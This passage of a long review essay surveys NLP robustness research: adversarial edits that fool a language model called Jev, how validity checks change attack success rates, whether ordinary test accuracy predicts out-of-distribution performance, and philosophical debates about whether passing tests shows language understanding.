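Random variation in Jev's answers does not explain these results. Lan and colleagues ran each unaltered review eight times, and Jev never changed a correct answer to a wrong one. They also had a language model paraphrase each review up to four times without access to Jev's responses. These paraphrases fooled Jev on 2.0 percent of the reviews, and on 1.0 percent after the check. The attacks work because the program searches for the few wordings or spellings that Jev gets wrong.

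### Why the two studies differ on small edits

In *JevAdvBench*, synonyms and paraphrases each flip less than 10 percent of Jev's answers, whereas small edits in *DecisionRobust* flip nearly three quarters of the answers on film reviews. The results for individual methods explain most of the difference. The table combines results from the two formats in which Lan and colleagues presented the reviews, a choice between labels and a set of yes-or-no questions. Success rates are percentages, and the average number of queries covers four datasets, including the reviews.

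| Method | What it changes | Success, all edits | Success, checked edits | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | characters | 94.9 | 59.2 | 5,756 |
| SememePSO | words | 64.3 | 13.3 | 2,027 |
| TextFooler | words | 30.6 | 12.2 | 329 |
| DeepWordBug | characters | 22.4 | 18.4 | 115 |
| SCPN | sentence structure | 12.2 | 1.0 | 11 |
| All attacks together | | 96.9 | 70.4 | |

After the check, the two word-based methods succeed on 12 to 13 percent of the reviews, not much more than the 9.1 percent for synonyms in *JevAdvBench*. SCPN, which paraphrases sentences, does worse than the paraphrases in *JevAdvBench*, and DeepWordBug comes fairly close to the 24.1 percent for character changes there. Charmer is the exception, and it used more than five times as many queries as the largest budget in *JevAdvBench* allows.

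The two headline figures also measure different things. Lan and colleagues count a review as a failure if any method fools Jev, while the figures of 8.0 and 9.1 percent each describe one kind of edit. Without Charmer, the other methods together could have fooled Jev on between 18 and 54 percent of the reviews, depending on how much their successes overlapped. In *JevAdvBench*, at least one kind of edit succeeded on 91.5 percent of the questions, but that combined figure includes arguments and commands.

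How often attacks succeed also depends on the material. The attacks in *DecisionRobust* succeeded on only 3.3 percent of the items when the task was to select the right software function for a request. A one-sentence review often expresses its opinion in a word or two, so once those words have changed, there may be little other text to support the right answer.

Changing characters is not generally more damaging than changing words. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues, 2025) found that word changes did more damage in attacks on three open models using MMLU questions, but its character-based method was DeepWordBug. The thoroughness of the search seems to matter more than the type of edit. Neither study of Jev has shown how low its accuracy could go, since a larger search budget or a better method might find valid edits for some of the remaining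 13 reviews.

### How the check decides the result

The table shows how much the success rates depend on which edits count.

| Study | Test | Before the check (percent) | After the check (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | BERT, film reviews, TextFooler | 86.6 | 10.6 |
| Lan and colleagues | Jev, all items | 69.7 | 36.6 |
| Lan and colleagues | Jev, choosing the relevant passage (NevIR) | 98.0 | 20.4 |
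| *JevAdvBench* | Jev, synonyms | 27.5 | 9.1 |
| *JevAdvBench* | Jev, added options that are almost right | 38.4 | 8.3 |
| *JevAdvBench* | Jev, all edits | 55.1 | 46.3 |

A search for edits that change a system's answer produces a larger share of invalid items than random editing does. If one edit in twenty changes the correct answer, random editing produces 5 percent invalid items. But a system that reads well will change its answer on exactly those edits, and the search program stops at the first changed answer. If the system were perfect, every edit the search found would be invalid. Items that people write to fool a model have the same problem.

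The "after" figures also differ in meaning. When *JevAdvBench* rejects an edit, it removes that edit from the calculation. Lan and colleagues keep the item and count the attack as a failure. *JevAdvBench* also reports the rate by this stricter method, which gives 32.3 percent rather than 46.3. A rejected edit does not prove that no valid edit exists, so the stricter rate is closer to a lower limit. The 46.3 percent rate covers only the questions for which the search ended on a valid edit, and those may not be typical.

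Language models did most of the checking in both studies, and they make mistakes. For *JevAdvBench*, another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged 52 of the edits case by case. The first round of review agreed with it 75.0 percent of the time, but most of that agreement could have come from chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.14. It rose to 0.41 in a stricter second round. These values are low for a step that removed more than a quarter of the edits, and the comparison used no human judgments as a standard.

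The check in *DecisionRobust* can reject valid edits and accept invalid ones. A valid edit does not count if it fools one of the two checking models as well as Jev, so the check misses weaknesses that the models share. The check can also count an edit that makes a review ambiguous, if both checking models still give the original label. People reviewed only the edits that Lan and colleagues selected for a smaller final set, not the full collection behind the 73.5 percent figure.

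Some edits cannot change the correct answer, so they avoid the dispute. Reordering the answer options is one such edit, and Jev handled it well. Reordering the facts in questions that combine several pieces of evidence changed 72.0 percent of its answers. But that figure comes from only 25 questions that Jev first got right, drawn from a handful of scenarios in *JevAdvBench*, and its 95 percent interval runs from 33 to 100 percent.

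### Edits found on one system and tried on another

An edit that fools only the system it was designed for may exploit a quirk of that system, while one that fools many systems points to a weakness they share, if the label is still correct. Jia and Liang's gibberish worked mostly on the system it was designed for. Word strings that reduced one system's F1 to 7.6 left a system of another design at 57.1. Their grammatical sentences transferred much better, with F1 scores of 27.3 and 40.3 for the same two systems.

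The results for Jev show a similar contrast. In *DecisionRobust*, Charmer fooled Jev on 93.1 percent of the items for which it produced an edit that passed the check, but the same edits fooled five other decision models only 12.9 to 28.2 percent of the time. The flawed arguments in *JevAdvBench* flipped between 55.0 and 96.0 percent of the correct answers of eight open models, although nobody had searched for arguments that would fool those models. Rewording that targeted Jev flipped at most 12.2 percent of their answers. So these irrelevant arguments mislead many decision models, while many of the successful spelling changes work only on Jev. Other spelling changes may be just as damaging to the other models, but only a search aimed at those models would find them.

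Someone can also build an adversarial test to favour a particular system. Dubrovsky and colleagues restricted the search to edits that misled one chosen model while the others still answered correctly. Before this restriction, the models' average losses in accuracy rarely differed by more than five percentage points. The restricted edits could change the models' ranking, though the questions looked much the same to a human reader.

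## Whether ordinary accuracy predicts performance on harder tests

People choosing between models often know only their scores on ordinary tests. If models that scored higher on these tests also did better on harder ones, the scores would be useful even though the items are easy. Researchers have checked this by giving many models both kinds of test.

### Scores that rise together

The best evidence that ordinary accuracy predicts performance on harder tests comes from image models. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classifiers to large neural networks. They tested each model on new images from the same source as its training data and on images from a different source. For many pairs of sources, plotting one score against the other gave points close to a straight line. For 219 models trained on ImageNet, a large photo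 collection, the line accounted for 99.6 percent of the variation in scores on a re-creation of the ImageNet test.

The points form a straight line only after a change of scale. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the relation is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{old}})+b$$

With *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0, for example, a score of 90 percent on the old source corresponds to 81.5 percent on the new one, and 99 percent corresponds to 94.8 percent. Every model loses a predictable amount of accuracy.

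Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise in a simple model with two labels. Each input is a long list of numbers, scattered with standard deviation σ around one average for the first label and around its mirror image for the second. A classifier multiplies the numbers by weights θ, adds them up and picks a label by the sign of the sum. The new source multiplies the averages by α and the scatter by γ, and also moves the averages a distance β in some direction Δ (a vector of length 1). It follows that

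$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{old}})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^{\top}\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The last fraction is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the change. When the lists are long, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given θ, so this term is close to zero and all classifiers fall on one line. But if an adversary picks the direction after seeing the classifiers, the term can be large and can differ between classifiers, so Miller and colleagues say that adversarial changes do not follow the line.

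Ordinary accuracy also fails to predict performance under some naturally occurring changes in the data. When models that detected tumours in tissue images with 95 percent accuracy were tested on images from another hospital, their accuracy ranged from about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing, to 95 percent.

### The same comparison for language

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, compared more than 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other question-answering datasets. Models that scored higher on SQuAD again tended to score higher on the other datasets, and the type of neural network made no difference to this trend.

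Models that answered without training on SQuAD, zero-shot or with a few examples in the prompt, did better on the other datasets than SQuAD-trained models with the same SQuAD score. The best SQuAD-trained model beat the best model with examples in its prompt by more than ten points on SQuAD, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of performance on other datasets if the model trained on data from the same source as the test. Jev's training data are unpublished, so outsiders cannot adjust its score for this.

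*BOSS*, which pairs each ordinary dataset with three unfamiliar ones, also shows a positive correlation between accuracy on the two kinds, according to *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024). But the drops in accuracy in *BOSS* are probably larger than usual. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that *BOSS*'s creators chose the unfamiliar datasets partly because a baseline model did much worse on them.

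On film reviews, an ordinary score predicts performance on a harder test in some cases but not in others. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports results for ten models trained on IMDB's long reviews by members of the public and tested on both IMDB reviews and SST-2's short sentences by professional critics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models. The first three are older networks that start from ready-made numerical codes for words (word2vec or GloVe). The other three were first trained on large amounts of running text.

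| Model | IMDB | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with word2vec | 89.9 | 63.7 |
| ConvNet with word2vec | 91.0 | 83.0 |
| LSTM with GloVe | 91.3 | 79.9 |
| BERT base | 91.8 | 87.6 |
| BERT large | 92.9 | 88.6 |
| RoBERTa | 94.3 | 91.0 |

The two rankings of all ten models are similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.88 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). But the first four models in the table are within two points of each other on IMDB and spread over 24 points on SST-2.

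### One hundred copies of BERT

Those four models differ in design, so one might expect them to behave differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, removed nearly all such differences by training 100 copies of BERT on MultiNLI, each starting from the same pretrained network. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

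On MultiNLI's own 9,815 evaluation items, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. They also mostly made the same mistakes. All of them got the same 6,526 items right and the same 526 wrong, and on average two copies agreed on 93.1 percent of the labels.

The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, the challenge set for word-overlap shortcuts. The copies' results were fairly similar to one another on five of its six main groups of items. In the sixth, the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise and does not follow from it. Accuracy on this group ranged from 5 to 55 percent and averaged 28 percent. The table shows the percent accuracy for each sentence type in the group.

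| Premise / hypothesis | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. / The artist mentioned the senators. | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. / The doctors saw the manager. | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. / The banker called the tourists. | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. / The presidents saw the tourists. | 12 | 45 | 72 |
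| The senators were helped by the managers. / The senators helped the managers. | 0 | 1 | 4 |

One copy never detected the change in meaning when the subject and object were swapped, while another detected it two times out of three. Nobody could have told these copies apart by their ordinary scores. But every copy failed on passives, as the last row shows.

These results also limit what we can conclude from the original HANS study, in which BERT never rejected a swapped subject and object. That failure may have been partly bad luck in a single training run. A comparison of two models on HANS can also reflect luck if it uses only one copy of each.

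The copies may have settled on different solutions during training. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues, who pictured training as moving downhill through a landscape whose height is the model's error. The copies that did relatively well on the rearranged sentences ended up in a different valley from those that relied on word overlap.

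BERT's score of 84 percent left plenty of room for error, but networks that score above 99 percent on an ordinary test can also differ widely on harder ones. In a 2018 experiment cited by McCoy and colleagues, Weber and colleagues trained 50 copies of a network to replace symbols. All 50 consistently scored above 99 percent on the ordinary test, but on the harder test where they varied most, their scores ranged from close to 0 to over 90 percent. The task was artificial, so the result shows that such a spread is possible at this level of accuracy, but not how common it is for real language.

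### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give this problem a general form. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same accuracy on new data from the training source. If R(f) is a model's expected error on that source and ε a small tolerance, these models make up the set

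$$\mathcal{F}^{*}=\{f:\;R(f)\le \min_{g}R(g)+\varepsilon\}$$

The training procedure selects for low error, so arbitrary details such as the random seed determine which of the low-error models it returns. These models may follow different rules. For example, very few MultiNLI pairs contradict the word-overlap rule, so a model that follows the rule on those pairs and reads the others properly loses almost no accuracy.

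D'Amour and colleagues extended the BERT experiment by also pretraining BERT five times with different random seeds, then training each version on MultiNLI 20 times. The resulting 100 models scored between 83.4 and 84.4 percent on the ordinary test. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.07 with accuracy on HANS and 0.05 with accuracy on the stress test that replaces words with their opposites. The correlation reached about 0.4 for spelling errors. Most of the harder tests were also only weakly correlated with each other, so a model that did well on one could easily do badly on another.

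Scores were higher on another task in the same study, in which models decide whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0 and 96.5 percent. To see how much the models relied on stereotypes, the researchers compared each model's tendency to link "he" or "she" to a profession with the actual share of women in that profession. The correlation was 0.26 for one model and 0.51 for another.

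Sometimes a shortcut raises the ordinary score, so the ordinary test conflicts with the real task. This problem differs from underspecification. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) illustrates it with an invented task in which an object's shape determines its label and its colour usually matches the label. When the colour matched 98 percent of the time, a standard classifier came close to 99 percent accuracy on its training data but got only 14 percent right after the link between colour and label was reversed. A classifier that used only shape scored about 85 percent both times, so the model with the better ordinary score was the worse choice. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can produce the same reversal in ranking across many models.

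When training is underspecified, a model that avoids the shortcut can score as high on the ordinary test as models that rely on it. Developers can therefore train several copies of a model and use a harder test to choose among them, without giving up accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### Why prediction fails near 100 percent

A correlation depends on how much the models differ. Suppose a model's score on a harder test equals its ordinary score minus some constant, plus an unrelated deviation *e* that typically amounts to two points. The correlation between the two scores is then

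$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var(ordinary)}}{\text{Var(ordinary)}+\text{Var}(e)}}$$

The correlation *r* is 0.98 when ordinary scores are spread evenly between 60 and 99.5 percent, but only 0.21 when they are spread evenly between 98 and 99.5 percent, even though the relation between the tests is the same. The drop may be smaller in practice, because a small gain near the top of the ordinary test can correspond to a larger gain on the harder one. On the line with *a* = 0.7, models that score between 98 and 99.5 percent on the ordinary test would score between 92.5 and 96.4 percent on the harder test.

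Sampling error makes prediction even harder, because the 95 percent confidence interval for 990 correct answers out of 1,000 covers nearly the whole range of these models' scores.

Even a second test from the same source may rank such models differently. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on 1,000 copies of BERT trained to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The copies' test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but their true accuracies had an estimated standard deviation of 0.21 points. The best 15 percent of copies on one set of items scored only 0.09 points above average on another, so most of their lead on the first set was luck.

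The correlation of 0.07 in D'Amour and colleagues' study comes from models within one point of each other in ordinary accuracy, so it does not contradict the strong correlations among more varied models. But the narrow range cannot account for the other finding, that models with nearly equal ordinary accuracy can score 50 points apart on HANS sentences.

### What scale has changed

*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) tested 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters on 101 pairings of a training set and a test that other researchers had used to study robustness. In 14 of the pairings whose test data came from an unfamiliar source, at least one model scored above 90 percent on the ordinary test and no more than three points lower on the unfamiliar one. Some of these natural changes in the data had therefore stopped being a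 problem, often even for small models.

Models with high ordinary accuracy did well on some challenge sets and poorly on others. The best opinion classifier scored 95.7 percent on the edited film reviews in the IMDB contrast set, about the same as on the ordinary test. In natural language inference, the best model on the third round of Adversarial NLI scored only 49.6 percent, compared with about 92 percent on an ordinary test. Larger models generally did better on CheckList's simple tests of single abilities, but the gains levelled off well below a perfect score.

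Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, trained models with up to 32 billion parameters on 128 SNLI examples each. They used a two-label version of the task, so guessing would score 50 percent. PAWS, in the last column, contains pairs of sentences with nearly the same words but often different meanings.

| Model | SNLI | MultiNLI | HANS | Adversarial NLI | PAWS |
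|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 94.2 | 78.6 | 51.4 | 50.6 | 50.6 |
| OPT, 30 billion | 96.1 | 86.0 | 58.8 | 53.0 | 49.7 |
| OLMo2, 7 billion | 90.6 | 70.7 | 61.8 | 56.3 | 64.6 |
| OLMo2, 32 billion | 98.0 | 84.1 | 66.7 | 65.4 | 69.6 |

The largest OLMo2 model scored 98 percent on SNLI but got a third of the HANS items wrong. Within each family, the larger model in the table did better on nearly every test. Between families, ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of performance on the harder tests. The smaller OLMo2 model scored lower than both OPT models on SNLI and MultiNLI, but higher on HANS, Adversarial NLI and PAWS.

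Boglioni and colleagues also asked whether a model that does better than expected on one unfamiliar test does so on others. At many points during training, they predicted the model's score on each unfamiliar test from its ordinary score, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. They correlated these differences between pairs of tests. Some correlations were positive and others negative, and the same two tests could correlate positively in one model and negatively in another. Larger models showed no clearer pattern.

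Findings are mixed on whether model size alone narrows the gap on natural changes. Du and colleagues report smaller gaps for the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa than for the base versions. But in Hendrycks and colleagues' film-review experiment, BERT base and BERT large both lost 4.3 points moving from IMDB to SST-2, and Awadalla and colleagues found only a weak relation between size and robustness. The amount and variety of training text may matter more. RoBERTa, which was trained on more text than BERT large, lost 3.3 points.

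For recent models, part of the gap may also come from contamination. *ThinkBench* (2025) rewrote reasoning problems and found that every model did somewhat worse on the new versions, though larger models generally lost less. It attributes the drop to the models having already seen some of the original problems. If so, the original scores overstated the models' ability even on those problems.

Adversarial edits to film reviews still cause at least one current system, Jev, to lose most of its correct answers. But the studies of Jev did not isolate the effect of model size, and Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, attacked only the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. These experiments therefore do not show how much scale has helped models withstand a determined search for edits that cause errors.

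### Where the evidence agrees and clashes

Both bodies of evidence show that large differences in ordinary accuracy help predict which model will do better on new kinds of text, provided the models learned the task in similar ways. For example, a question-answering model that does badly on SQuAD is unlikely to beat a much better one on news articles. Both also show that this pattern does not extend to adversarial tests.

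The findings conflict on whether models with nearly equal ordinary scores also score nearly equally on data from a new source that wasn't designed to be difficult. For the image datasets where the relationship is tightest, Miller and colleagues conjecture that ordinary accuracy determines accuracy on the new source to within one percentage point. The film-review models differed by much more than that on SST-2, which nobody had built to make them fail. To find out whether accuracy on a new source follows a linear trend with ordinary accuracy, researchers need labelled examples from that source, and they can use those examples to measure the model's accuracy directly.

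Similarity between the original and new sources of text may give an earlier warning of poor performance. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tested programs that detect machine-written text after training each on the output of one language model. The programs did better on another model's output when a simple classifier had more trouble telling the two models' writing apart, with a correlation of 0.755. The comparison needs only samples from each source, so a company could make it before anyone has labelled the new inputs.

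## What passing and failing show about understanding

More tests make it easier to predict what a system will do with new inputs, but they do not settle whether it understands language, because people disagree about what understanding is. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, in which 51 percent agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language "in some non-trivial sense" and 49 percent disagreed.

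Mitchell and Krakauer divide the dispute into three questions. Are language models the kind of thing that can understand? If so, do they form concepts, meaning internal models of cause and effect in the world? If they don't, could an enormous store of statistical correlations serve the same function? *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the debate as ongoing.

How much a test result should matter depends on how likely it would be with and without understanding. If U means that a system understands and R is its result, then

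$$\frac{P(U\mid R)}{P(\text{not }U\mid R)}=\frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not }U)}\times\frac{P(R\mid U)}{P(R\mid\text{not }U)}$$

Suppose a system that understands language has a 0.9 probability of scoring 99 percent. If a system without understanding has a 0.8 probability of doing the same, the score multiplies the odds of understanding by only about 1.1. If the second probability is 0.01 instead, the score multiplies the odds by 90. People who distrust high scores mostly argue that a system could get them without understanding, while those who distrust low scores argue that a system could understand and still fail.

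### A machine that stores every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) imagines programmers who record every conversation two people could type in an hour, as long as one of them always replies sensibly. A simple machine searches the recordings. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

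The machine replies sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its answers. An intelligent system need not work like a human brain, and Block would count Martians with a very different psychology as intelligent. But some processes, such as looking up a stored reply, rule intelligence out.

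One objection to Block's argument is that nobody could build the machine. Block takes an old estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. A conversation of 100 such sentences could then go in (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is. That answers the objection, but since no real system could store the list, his argument gives little reason to doubt a real system that converses well.

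Simple classification tests are much easier to pass from memory. On Block's figures, a table with a positive or negative label for every meaningful 20-word sentence would have 10¹⁵ entries. At one bit each, the labels would fill 125 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. Labelling one sentence per second, however, would take a person about 32 million years. If the test items are known in advance, a table of 1,000 entries is enough for a perfect score on 1,000 items. A contaminated model may work partly like Block's machine, so a score on items written after its training ended is better evidence of understanding.

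Block also considers a narrower definition, based on Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's work, on which intelligence means replying sensibly without such explosive growth in search. He answers that this definition already sets a condition on the internal process, so adopting it means accepting his point. He is right, but outsiders can sometimes check this condition without looking inside. If a model is far too small to store the answers and still does well on new items, it isn't just looking them up. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, rejects his conclusion and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

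### Questions that resist cheap tricks

A system that doesn't store answers may still use shortcuts. Levesque (2014), in *On Our Best Behaviour*, asks what we learn when "cheap tricks" produce a good imitation of intelligent behaviour. To answer the question "Could a crocodile run a steeplechase?", a person might think about the animal's short legs and the height of the hurdles, while a program can answer "no" simply because it finds no record of a crocodile in a steeplechase.

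Levesque had already proposed a test designed to prevent this, made of sentence pairs like the one about the trophy and the suitcase. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* lists the rules for writing them. One rule excludes "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", since pills cannot be pregnant. Another excludes a pair in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

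As with Niven and Kao's mirrored arguments, a shortcut that ignores the changed word is right on only one item of each pair. If a test contains both sentences of every pair and a system answers a share *a* of the sentences correctly, each mistake spoils at most one pair, so

$$\text{share of pairs with both answers right}\;\ge\;1-2(1-a)=2a-1$$

A system that scores 50 percent may not have gotten any pair entirely right, but one that scores 90.1 percent must have gotten at least 80.2 percent of the pairs entirely right.

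Progress was fast once it began. At a competition in 2016, the best of six systems answered 58 percent of 60 pronoun questions correctly. In November 2019, Sakaguchi and colleagues, who built WinoGrande, reached 90.1 percent on a standard set of 273 sentences of Levesque's type. English-speaking adults average 92 percent, according to *The Winograd Schema Challenge*.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, co-written by two of the people who developed the test with Levesque, does not accept this as proof of common sense. Some of the sentences broke the test's rules because word associations gave away the answer. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and "it" needs repairing, and people speak of repairing roofs far more often than trees. But only 37 of the 273 sentences were like this, and a system that solved all 37 and guessed the rest would score about 57 percent, so they cannot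 explain a score of 90. The paper also cites experiments in which scores dropped significantly after researchers changed the format, the training and the scoring, and it reports that models often could not pick the right explanation for a correct answer. These findings are a more serious objection, though they concern models from 2022 and earlier, which were far weaker than today's.

Some people had expected the test to fail as a measure of understanding. Douglas Hofstadter warned in 2011 that engineers would find clever techniques for this one type of sentence without addressing the wider problem of understanding. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on language models and meaning, recalls a 2015 panel where someone asked Leora Morgenstern, one of the test's proposers, what it would mean if a statistical system passed. She answered, "the WSC is not the test we thought it was". Flaws that researchers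 later found support her answer, but the essay points out that someone who gave it about every test would be closed to all evidence.

A variant with invented words is harder to pass by association. When people read that a ball crashed through a table because "it" was made of styrofoam, they know that "it" is the table. Levesque replaces "styrofoam" with "XYZZY", a made-up material, and tells the reader that it is 98 percent air. People can still work out the answer, but if the word and its description are new, a system cannot have learned an association between XYZZY and tables from its training text.

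### Form without meaning

Bender and Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on form, the text itself, cannot learn meaning. They imagine two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, studies the messages for a long time and then takes one person's place. It might manage small talk. But if the other person grabs some sticks, reports that a bear is attacking and asks what to do, the octopus cannot help, because it has never encountered a bear, a stick or anything else the words refer to.

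The argument depends partly on how meaning is defined. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, accepts it if meaning is a relation between language and something outside language, since a system that learns only from text never has access to that relation. But on this definition, a translation program could have a detailed internal model of the world, use it to interpret every sentence, and still count as working without meaning. The argument therefore can't be used to predict how well such a program translates, or whether a classifier scores 50 or 99 percent. Bowman adds that it does not justify strong predictions about models that also learn from images or are trained to produce labels.

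Bender and Koller also made predictions about behaviour. They gave GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, some simple arithmetic and a few prompts about the bear. It failed, and they argued that such arithmetic was beyond any pure language model. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, the blogger Gwern Branwen then gave the same kind of prompts to GPT-3. It got the arithmetic right, contrary to Bender and Koller's prediction, and produced reasonable advice about the bear after some rewording.

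They predict more broadly that a system trained only on text would fail some sufficiently sensitive test. Koller described this as the view that unrestricted communication would eventually expose the system. Passing any one test cannot refute this prediction, because the system could still fail another.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

Other researchers think behaviour is the right thing to look at, provided there is enough of it. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich argues that understanding language consists of many capabilities, and that a system can have some and lack others. *To Dissect an Octopus* uses this view to argue against Bender and Koller. The philosopher Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes, wrote in 1976 that a robot that behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker would have as much right as a person to be credited with knowing what words mean, even if its internal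 mechanism were entirely different.

We judge people in much the same way. A teacher checks whether a pupil has understood a story by asking questions about it, not by examining the pupil's brain, and asks different questions if the pupil may have memorized the answers. On Dietterich's view, a 99 percent score on film reviews can naturally be read as showing that the system can tell what ordinary reviews express, whether or not it can follow a contract.

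The view needs a way to decide which abilities count and how reliable they must be. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes a framework that people can adapt by choosing the questions, answers and explanations they require. Two people may still choose differently, but they can argue about specific questions and run the tests. Block would still object, because he would want to know how the system produced its answers, however many abilities it showed.

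### When a failure hides an ability

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, explains the difference between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. For example, a baby who drops a favourite toy apparently knows that things fall and lacks only the motor control to hold on to it. When psychologists showed infants objects that floated without support, the infants stared at them longer than at objects resting on a surface.

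The distinction matters for language models because researchers often test them on something other than what they learned to do. *To Dissect an Octopus* discusses an experiment in which BERT had to complete the sentence "A robin is not a ...". Its top two suggestions were "robin" and "bird". But BERT had learned to predict missing words in ordinary text, which isn't the same as completing sentences truthfully. For example, people write about black sheep disproportionately often, because nobody needs to mention that a sheep is white. BERT may therefore have understood "not" despite its answers, although they don't show that it did.

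Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, and takes most of his examples from image recognition. Researchers can give machines human limitations. When they added a model of the human retina to image classifiers and searched for edits that fooled the classifiers, those edits also misled people who saw the pictures briefly. Researchers can also give people the limitations of machines. When people had to choose from a machine's list of labels for patterns they would normally call meaningless, they picked the machine's answer more often than chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes how much this agreement shows. Finally, people and machines may need different materials to show the same ability, just as a psychologist might reward a child with stickers and an adult with money.

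The most useful way to check results on altered language items is to give people the same items. Jia and Liang's distracting sentences lowered people's scores by about a third as many points as they lowered the systems' scores, and crowd workers also did worse on HANS, the challenge set for word-overlap shortcuts, than on ordinary items. Comparing a machine with a person who is assumed to make no mistakes will exaggerate the machine's deficiency. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this bias "anthropofabulation".

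Some failures remain even when models and people are compared fairly. Researchers trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all of them stayed at or near chance, though people find the task trivial. The shapes were clear and there were only two labels, so seeing more detail or having more labels would not have helped. The networks seem to have lacked the ability to tell same from different. BERT's failure on HANS is an intermediate case because people did not share its pattern of errors, but extra training largely corrected it.

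### Old failures and current systems

Bowman, who also led the work on SNLI, worries that researchers describe the failures of old models as if they applied to current ones. His main example is Jia and Liang's experiment. Papers published years later still cited it as evidence about "current" systems, although models had improved a lot by then. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | Year | Original questions | Distracting sentence chosen by search | Distracting sentence chosen at random |
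|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

Within two years, the gap between the original questions and the searched sentences shrank from 42 points to 20. The change was even greater on one set of Winograd sentences, where BERT scored slightly below chance and DeBERTa, a later model of a similar type, scored 96 percent. Yet when Bowman looked at ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained models, none covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT.

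Bowman also objects to measuring a model's ability by its score on items chosen because it failed them. The same method would make a careful person look incompetent. If someone labelled all 10,000 SNLI test items and matched the majority label 89 percent of the time, as individual annotators did on average, that person would score zero on a test made up of the other 1,100 items.

He proposes that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best current ones, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. A report of Jev's 26 percent accuracy on film reviews under attack should therefore say that Jev is a commercial model released in 2026, so it is not out of date, and that a program had searched for edits that fooled Jev in particular. The figure is poor evidence of how Jev handles unedited reviews, though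 it is good evidence that such edits exist.

### Making an item easier

Adversarial tests make items harder, but Parikh, Sai and colleagues (2019) made them easier in *Frustratingly Poor Performance of Reading Comprehension Models on Non-adversarial Examples*. They expected a system that understands to do much better when the passage contains an obvious hint, as a student who answers some reading questions correctly should.

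The researchers used RACE, a set of reading questions from English exams, each with four possible answers. People score about 90 percent. The researchers trained five models on the ordinary questions, then tested them on easier versions. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the five models.

| Change to the test items | Correct answers (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 41.8 to 44.1 |
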